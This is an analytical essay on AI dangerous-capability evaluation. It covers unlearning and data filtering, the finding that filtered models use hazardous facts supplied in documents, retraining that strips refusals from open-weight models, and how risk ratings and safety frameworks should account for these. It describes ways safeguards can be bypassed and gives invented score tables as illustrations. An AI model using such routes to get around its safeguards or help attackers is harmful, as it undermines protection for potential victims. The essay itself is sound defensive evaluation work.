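O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the models could use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt. From the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers in the WMDP collection, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions that an expert could answer from memory and a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract but not without it. The closed-book prompts contained only the question, while the open-book prompts also included the abstract.

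The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given it. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research organisation that led the study, suggests that the small remaining gap may exist because the best answers combine information in the text with knowledge in the weights.

This is good evidence for the central claim of *UnUnlearning*, because filtering removed the facts but left the model able to understand text about them. But the test was easy. EleutherAI compares it to a search tool that always finds the right passage, with nothing misleading in it. The questions were also meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, so a model could often answer by matching words in the question to words in the text. A harder test would use questions whose answers follow from two abstracts together but appear in neither.

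O'Brien and colleagues also note that when dangerous information is easy to search for, a person could look it up without a model. This is a fair point for a simple question about an abstract, but a weaker one for hacking, where someone who has read a published description often still has to do the hardest work.

### Later tests and possible defences

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the open-book test on a larger model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes confining unwanted knowledge to particular weights during training and then deleting those weights. It cites both *UnUnlearning* and *Deep Ignorance* and predicts, but does not show, that its models have the same weakness.

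Rathi and Radford have since shown that filtering can work much better. They removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion weights by hiding individual medical words and phrases in the training data rather than dropping whole documents. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing. When the researchers filtered whole documents, the figure was about 30 times less. These tests measured what the weights contained, and someone could still supply a medical textbook in the prompt.

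Another of their results could help with that problem. The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones. After being taught to refuse medical questions, the models trained with medical words hidden refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and hardly ever refused ordinary requests. A model may therefore be able to recognise and decline questions about a subject it knows nothing about. These results don't establish whether it would also decline when the prompt contains a document on the subject.

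O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking as a defence against supplied documents. It trains a model so that text on the unwanted subject disrupts the model's internal processing. Filtered models with circuit breaking did badly on the open-book questions even though the prompt contained the answer. The strongly filtered model with circuit breaking also lost some general knowledge, with its MMLU score falling from 43.2% to 39.5%. No model in the study, with or without circuit breaking, withstood attackers who could change the weights as well as supply the text.

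The weakness can even be useful to a developer who keeps the weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a filtered model together with a database of the sensitive material, and giving other users the same model without the database.

#### Whether removal lasts

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) studied how much further training a model needs to regain removed knowledge. Again using medicine as a stand-in, they combined filtering with regular steps during the original training that pushed the model away from medical text. At about one billion weights, their model needed 20 times as much further training as a model with filtering alone to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. Unlearning applied after the original training raised the requirement only about 1.5 times.

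Every model they tested eventually regained the knowledge, and even the most resistant one needed only 0.01% as much text as its original training used. The models in *Deep Ignorance* recovered much more slowly, still scoring below the unfiltered model after some 300 million tokens. The two figures are hard to compare, however, because that study used larger models and measured answers to exam questions.

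Making removal last matters less when the attacker has the right document. A model that relearns a subject very slowly can still understand a page about it and use it immediately. A good result in *DETER* is therefore no evidence that a model is safe with documents in its context.

### Would the result hold for hacking?

The open-book questions required only facts. Hacking also requires ordinary programming skills, and few people would want a model with those skills removed.

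Documents might easily restore hacking ability, because a useful model keeps its programming skills. Those skills make a description of an attack usable, like "big" and "striped" in the tiger example. But building an exploit may also take skills that a model develops only by training on many exploits, and if a filter removed those examples, a manual might not replace them. The agents in *ExploitGym* had enormously different results even though they all had the same information about each flaw.

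O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, but works poorly for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. The details of a particular vulnerability fit the first description, but the ability to notice that a program fails to check its input carefully enough probably doesn't, since a model can learn it from any good guide to secure programming.

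#### What the WMDP cyber questions measure

WMDP has 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security. For each question, the model only has to pick one of four answers. The cyber questions follow the stages of an attack: gathering information about a target, finding a flaw and preparing an exploit, using the exploit, and acting inside the system afterwards. Some are about well-known security tools, and others require the model to interpret source code, low-level machine instructions or network data. A few involve very simple exploits.

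According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into an attack. Amazon's Nova Premier may be such a high-scoring model. The inference from a low score holds only when the model works from memory, because the score is little evidence of what the model can do when the missing facts are in its context.

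#### Attempts to remove cyber knowledge

Several research groups have used these questions to test unlearning. Li and colleagues developed a method that lowered WMDP scores and mostly preserved general ability. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a large drop in scores on the offensive cyber questions and little effect on general computing questions. *AGT^AO* (2026) reports that a small open-weight model scored 50% in college computer science before its method was applied and 51% after. One competing method lowered that score to 15%, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the method damaged the model.

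In one example from *AGT^AO*, the "dangerous knowledge" to be removed is a single fact, that Windows does not store an old, weak form of a password if the password is long enough. One sentence in the prompt would restore it. The model was supposed to keep other knowledge, such as which kind of fuzzing suits a given program, which is useful to both attackers and defenders. Li and colleagues warn that unlearning may harm defenders as much as attackers in cyber security, and they suggest giving approved professionals the unmodified model.

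Research on unlearning computer code shows how hard it is to separate hacking from programming:

| What the researchers tried to remove | Result |
|---|---|
| Specific pieces of memorised code | Possible with little damage, according to *UNBIND* |
| Hacking ability, with programming kept | Tested only with questions about knowledge |
| Programming as a whole, with mathematics kept | Possible, according to *Reveal and Release* |

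*UNBIND* (2026) describes a method that cut the overlap between a model's output and the targeted code by at least 97%, while the model solved at most eight fewer problems across two programming benchmarks. The method changes the model's internal signals as it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. But a model that no longer reproduces one program may still be able to write another that does the same job, so the method might not prevent it from producing a working exploit. In *Reveal and Release* (2025), a model's success rate on one set of programming problems fell to zero, though it could still solve mathematics problems, so a developer could not use that approach for a coding assistant it wanted to sell.

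*Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) found that earlier unlearning methods left models practically unusable for writing code. *UNBIND* also describes how a model may seem to have forgotten the targeted knowledge when it has only become worse at programming. If such a model failed to hack when given a manual, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that text cannot replace the removed knowledge.

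#### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have removed hacking knowledge from a model, given it back in documents and then had the model attack a test system. The biology result makes it likely that a model could use missing facts about a vulnerability if documents supplied them, but it gives little reason to be confident that documents could make up for missing skills.

A direct test would need two models with the same training, except that one never saw material on attacking computers. The evaluator would first check that both are equally good at ordinary programming. Both would then attempt the same hacking challenges, with and without documents that explain the relevant methods but don't give the solutions.

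| | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 40% | 55% |
| Filtered model, outcome A | 10% | 50% |
| Filtered model, outcome B | 10% | 15% |

In outcome A, the documents close 40 points of the 45-point gap between the filtered model's baseline and the unfiltered model's best score, or 89%. Text would be a good substitute for most of the missing training. In outcome B, they close 5 points, or 11%, so the training must have given the unfiltered model something that the documents could not supply. The irrelevant-text control would be necessary either way.

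The main obstacle is that most research groups cannot afford to train a capable agent from scratch on filtered data. The existing filtered models are not good enough to work as agents. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the documentation for the models in the biology study, states that they do not follow instructions and often repeat themselves. Applying unlearning to an existing open-weight agent would be much cheaper, but if that agent then succeeded with a manual, researchers would again have to ask whether it had learned the skill from the manual or used the manual to recover knowledge still in its weights.

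## Judging risk from the weights or from the model in use

A documentation gain does not by itself show how dangerous a model is. A 30-point gain could take a model from 5% to 35% on simple exercises, or from 50% to 80% on realistic attacks against company networks. To rate the risk, an evaluator also has to decide who could supply the documents, what level of success would be dangerous, and how long the result will stay valid.

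### From a gain to a rating

A danger threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has to add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on risks of severe harm, sets two for cyber security. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes obstacles to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches the Critical threshold if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

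These descriptions don't specify a test score, so OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached the real threshold. An evaluator who tests the effect of documents also needs an indicative threshold, and should choose it before seeing any results.

#### Choosing the documents

The documents an evaluator chooses depend on the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that companies write detailed threat scenarios. Each scenario covers the attacker, the vulnerabilities and techniques involved, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. Companies then look for the points where AI would remove an obstacle. The evaluator can then ask which documents the attacker in the scenario could find, write or steal.

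| How the attacker gets it | Examples | Who could do so |
|---|---|---|
| Finds it | CVE entries, research papers, competition write-ups, security updates | Anyone, though choosing well takes skill |
| Writes it | A playbook, notes from earlier attacks | Someone with experience |
| Steals or buys it | The target's network diagrams, private source code, unpublished vulnerability reports | A group with money, or one that has already broken in |

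Every test should include public documents. For documents that attackers would write themselves, the evaluator can hire a security professional of roughly the attacker's skill and give them a few days to write a playbook without seeing the test tasks. Stolen documents need a separate condition because far fewer attackers could get them, and the evaluator can use realistic copies made for the simulated target. No test should include a finished exploit for the target, since the model would only have to copy it.

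The evaluator should test the agent once with public documents selected by an expert and once with a large collection that it has to search. In the earlier tests of skill files, most of the benefit disappeared when agents had to find the right file themselves. An experienced attacker may be able to choose documents as well as the expert did, but a novice may depend on the agent's search.

#### Comparing the score with the threshold

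A model's risk rating should depend on its success rate with documents, because that is the rate an attacker would get. A model that scores 60% without documents and 62% with them gains only 2 points, but it is more dangerous than one that rises from 5% to 35% on the same tasks. The gain is still useful because a model that depends heavily on documents may improve again when better ones appear.

To conclude that a model is below the threshold, the evaluator needs

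$$U_{\text{docs}} + m < T,$$

where $U_{\text{docs}}$ is the upper end of the 95% interval for the success rate with documents, $m$ is a margin for documents that may appear before the next test, and $T$ is the threshold. If the sum is higher than $T$, the evaluator has not shown that the model is dangerous, but cannot rule it out.

OpenAI was similarly cautious in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. After further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold.

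The margin is the hardest number to choose. An evaluator can estimate it by running an older model twice on the same tasks, first with the documents that were public when the model was released and then with those that were public a year later. The weights, tools and budget stay the same, so the difference in results shows how much a year of new documents added. The evaluator has to check that none of the later documents contains a solution to one of the tasks.

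### An invented example

Suppose a developer plans to release Model C. The threat scenario is a small criminal group that breaks into the networks of medium-sized companies. The evaluator builds 80 private tasks and runs each one five times per condition, with the same tools and token budget throughout. Before the test, security experts set the threshold at a 40% success rate per attempt, because they judge that a group with this rate could attack many more companies than it can now.

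| Condition | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General prompt, no documents | 18% | 12–24% |
| Agent searches public documents | 26% | 19–33% |
| Expert selects public documents | 45% | 37–53% |
| Expert's selection plus stolen internal documents | 58% | 50–66% |

To set the margin, the evaluator tests the developer's previous model with two sets of public documents. The model scores 21% with the documents available at its release and 27% with those available a year later, so the margin for a rating meant to last a year is 6 points.

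Without documents, Model C passes easily, since the upper end of its interval is 24% and the threshold is 40%. If the agent has to search for documents itself, the upper end is 33%, and the margin brings it to 39%, so the model only just passes. With documents chosen by an expert, it fails even before the evaluator adds the margin. The model is therefore below the threshold for a novice who leaves the search to the agent, but not for a group with one skilled member. Both could use the same release, so the developer has to plan for the skilled group.

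The threshold and the score also have to be based on the same number of attempts. With three attempts per target, Model C's success rate without documents could rise from 18% to about 45%, which would exceed a threshold of 40% per target.

The risk could also rise with no change to the weights or the documents. A better search tool could close part of the 19-point gap in the table between the agent's search and the expert's selection, and that could put the novice above the threshold.

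#### When to test again

A margin based on an average year will not cover an unusually useful document. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance what would make the rating out of date:

- a new public document explains a technique that the model lacked in several failed tasks
- someone publishes or leaks documents that counted as private in the test
- a new harness, tool or search system helps agents find or use documents
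- the developer gives users more access, such as the internet, a longer context or the ability to retrain the model
- attackers achieve something with the model that it could not do in the test
- the year covered by the margin ends.

When a paper on a new attack technique appears, the evaluator can first rerun the tasks that need that technique, with and without the paper in the prompt, and repeat the whole test only if the paper noticeably raises the success rate.

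A new model needs a new test, however, because the margin covers only new documents. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's score on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The 6-point margin in the example would not have covered that 49-point rise. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High.

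### What current rules ask testers to assume

The main developers' policies make assumptions about attackers, prompts and tools, but they do not set out a test that compares a model with and without documents. OpenAI rated Astra in September 2026 under its April 2025 framework, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that the company was rewriting it. The other two policies are version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

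| | Assumed attacker | Prompts and tools |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The attacker in its threat scenario, who can also retrain the model if OpenAI will release the weights | The model's highest settings, the best available harness and a version that almost never refuses |
| Google DeepMind | The attackers in its risk scenarios | Suitable harnesses and computing, plus "other augmentations" |
| Anthropic | People who use its products, or who steal or modify the weights | No detailed tests fixed in advance |

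Google DeepMind's wording most clearly allows for supplied documents. The company wants to assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model", and many of those will include manuals or a search tool. But its testers only "seek to" apply "appropriate" additions, so a test without documents might also comply. Elsewhere in the framework, the company recognises that other people may put far more effort into bringing out a model's capabilities than it puts into assessing risk.

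OpenAI's description of its tests mentions harnesses and settings but not documents. Documents still fall within its general aim, which is to approximate everything the assumed attacker could get out of the model. An attacker who could read a CVE entry would presumably give it to the model. OpenAI also calls the result of any single round of testing "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because harnesses and elicitation techniques keep improving.

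Anthropic, by contrast, says that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. Its table of recommendations sets four thresholds, which cover known chemical or biological weapons, new chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None of them covers hacking. If the same standard were applied to hacking, it would be up to the developer to explain why documents would not make its model dangerous, but the developer would not have to run any particular experiment.

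The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for tests that match the elicitation realistic attackers could achieve and the tools and harnesses people are likely to use. A hacking test without public documents seems unlikely to meet that standard. NIST, the American standards agency, also has voluntary guidance on misuse. The second draft, from January 2025, starts with the attackers who might misuse a model and the resources they have.

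#### Public documents as a yardstick

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the EU code and a California law on advanced AI. It divides cyber risk into three tiers, and the top two closely match the High and Critical thresholds. The lowest tier includes models whose help is "equivalent to publicly available resources". The *Preparedness Framework* similarly limits tracking to types of harm that people could not already cause with existing tools, such as those available in 2021.

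These rules measure a model's help against what public documents already provide. A chatbot that repeats a public manual adds little to it. In a documentation test, however, the model uses the manual. A manual cannot break into a network by itself, so a model that uses one may be dangerous even if everything in its prompt was already public. The right comparison is between attackers who have only the manual and attackers who also have the model. If the first group succeeds on 5% of targets and the second on 45%, the model has made a large difference.

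#### What makes developers test again

OpenAI's framework applies to new frontier models, agents substantially more capable than earlier ones, and updates with unexpectedly large improvements. It also applies when the company significantly changes how people can use an existing model, for example by releasing its weights or letting users retrain it. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment when a new version has materially better capabilities that could undermine the reasons for accepting the earlier version's risk.

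Most of these triggers involve a change to the model or to its users' access. A new research paper changes neither, so it could make a model more dangerous without triggering a new test. Both companies have some protection against this. OpenAI watches for better elicitation techniques and revises its tests when needed. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which should give a warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. It can lower them or test more often if progress is faster than expected.

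OpenAI's newer framework has a more useful provision. When the company accepts a risk, it records the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". An evaluator could do the same for documents, for example by recording that Model C's rating for novices no longer holds if someone publishes a well-organised collection of attack guides, or if a new search tool finds most of the documents that the expert selected.

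### The case for rating the weights

Some would argue that rating the weights is enough if testers give the model public documents. Anyone can paste a public manual into a prompt, and good harnesses spread quickly. If the model can support an attack with these, that attack is available to everyone who has the weights. The safeguards in the developer's product won't stop them, because they can run the model without those safeguards.

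This argument is strongest for a release that nobody can reverse. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models with published weights, points out that attackers could retrain the models to ignore their safety training, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor withdraw access. A developer in this position needs to know the worst that people could do with the weights, which a rating of one product would not show.

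Rating the weights is also practical, because thousands of products may use the same model and nobody could test them all. One careful test with the best public documents and tools covers many of these products, and buyers and regulators can use it to compare models under the same conditions.

The strongest reply is that "public documents and tools" covers only those that existed on the day of the test. Incalmo's attack software added 85 percentage points to Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on simulated networks, so a rating finished before it was built would have been badly wrong. If the rating included a margin large enough to cover such an improvement, almost every model would fail, and the rating would no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

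Private documents cause a similar problem. In the invented example, stolen internal documents added another 13 points. The developer can simulate such documents, but it cannot know what a future attacker will steal or how closely the simulated documents resemble the stolen ones.

### The case for rating the whole system

The opposing view is that risk is a property of the whole system: the weights, the harness, the documents, the people with access and the safeguards. A chatbot that cannot run commands and an agent inside a company's network may use the same weights but pose different risks. A rating of the weights can't account for what a company later connects the model to. If the company gives the agent access to its internal files, for example, anyone who takes control of the agent also gets the network diagrams that an outside attacker would have to steal.

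OpenAI's practice partly supports this view. It rated Astra as Critical "with the right tools and access", so the rating depends on more than the weights. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it assesses models and safeguards together at each stage, from isolated training to public release, and asks whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do and reach. It relies more on isolation during training, then shifts toward other controls once the model has wider access.

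Rating the whole system also allows uses that a rating of the weights might rule out. The developer of Model C could offer it through a service that blocks requests to attack networks, monitors for suspicious activity and gives security professionals wider access. The weights would still be above the threshold, but the service might be safe enough.

The strongest reply is that such a rating holds only while someone controls the system. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters, account checks or monitoring. Anthropic therefore asks for arguments that cover stolen and modified weights as well as normal use. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people build systems with them, and many will never have those systems rated.

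A good result for a system can also hide how capable its weights are. Krishna and colleagues concluded that Amazon's Nova Premier was safe for public release "under the current mitigation stack", which included refusals and content filters. That is a reasonable basis for approving Amazon's service, but it would not justify releasing the weights. The model can read 400-page documents, and the published capture-the-flag results do not show what it could do if given a relevant document and no filters.

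Each view is better suited to a different decision. A developer deciding whether to publish weights, or how carefully to guard them, should assess their risk with the best documents and tools an attacker could plausibly have. A developer deciding whether to offer a service should also assess the risk of the service, and reassess it when the documents, tools or access change. A test with a plain prompt and no documents is too weak for either decision, because it leaves out material that attackers can use with the weights and does not represent a system that retrieves documents for its users.

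### Models that attackers can retrain

An attacker can change an open-weight model's weights as well as its prompt. Retraining can remove refusals and may also build skills that documents cannot supply. A test that includes documents but leaves the weights unchanged therefore covers only part of what the attacker can do.

OpenAI tested for this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The original model did not reach the indicative thresholds for High capability in any area the company tracks. OpenAI then simulated an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software, relevant data and a large computing budget. It retrained one copy of the model for biology and another for hacking. The training rewarded each copy for answering harmful requests and for succeeding at tasks in its area. The hacking tasks were capture-the-flag challenges. An internal safety group reviewed the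 results and concluded that neither copy had reached High capability.

This is much stronger evidence than a test of the original model alone. OpenAI used the same kind of training system it uses for its own reasoning models, and few attackers have anything comparable. It also asked METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent. One change was to test better harnesses.

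However, the scores are lower bounds under OpenAI's own framework, and OpenAI used only one of many possible approaches to retraining, so another might produce higher scores. The conclusion also applies only to gpt-oss-120b, and later open-weight models need their own tests.

#### Retraining and documents together

The model card gives some reasons to expect that documents would help gpt-oss-120b. The model's training data ended in June 2024, so its weights contained nothing about vulnerabilities disclosed in the 14 months before its release. It also had relatively little factual knowledge for its ability. It came close to OpenAI's o4-mini in programming and mathematics, but without web access it answered 17% of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 23% for o4-mini. OpenAI notes that smaller models have less knowledge of the world and can make up for some of this by looking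 things up. A model with good general skills and large gaps in its knowledge is a natural candidate for a documentation gain, although a test of general facts does not measure how large the gain would be in hacking.

OpenAI's biology tests allowed for some of this. OpenAI trained that copy of the model to browse the web, so the tests included documents the model could find for itself. In two of the tests, OpenAI blocked certain sites and checked the records for signs of cheating. This is a useful precedent for hacking tests, but the biology tests did not compare results with and without documents selected by an expert.

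A complete test would vary retraining and documents separately. Here are invented results for an open-weight model with a danger threshold of 40%:

| | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 12% | 28% |
| Retrained weights | 24% | 50% |

Retraining alone adds 12 points and documents alone add 16, so the model stays below the threshold in both cases. Together they add 38 points, which takes it over the threshold. This could happen if practice on hacking challenges taught the model to carry out attacks, while the documents supplied facts about particular software. But if the retraining data covered the same material as the documents, the documents would add little after retraining. An evaluator cannot tell which will happen by testing retraining and documents separately.

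This test is still necessary when developers remove dangerous knowledge from a model before release, because filtered models in biology could use the missing facts when the prompt included them.

#### Similar models that are already public

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss-120b would add much to the biological capabilities already available from open-weight models. On most of the tests, at least one other open model scored about as well or better, so OpenAI judged the release unlikely to make a significant difference. Google DeepMind's framework allows similar reasoning when other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards.

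This is a fair argument about the effect of one release, but giving the models documents could change the comparison. Two models that both score 20% without documents might score 25% and 45% with them, and releasing the second would then give attackers something new. The argument can also justify a series of small increases, in which each developer compares its model with the last release and none is responsible for the total.

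#### A margin for weights that stay public

If a retest finds dangerous capabilities in a hosted model, the developer can add a filter or restrict access. The developer of an open-weight model can only warn people and help them repair the vulnerable software, so the safety margin for such a model has to cover the years people will use it, not just the time until the next test.

For Model C, a year of new documents added 6 points. If each year added about as much, a three-year margin would be 18 points. The upper estimate for a novice whose agent searches for documents would then be 33 + 18 = 51%, compared with 39% for a one-year margin. The developer could offer Model C to novices through a service that it retests every year, but the same results would count against publishing the weights.
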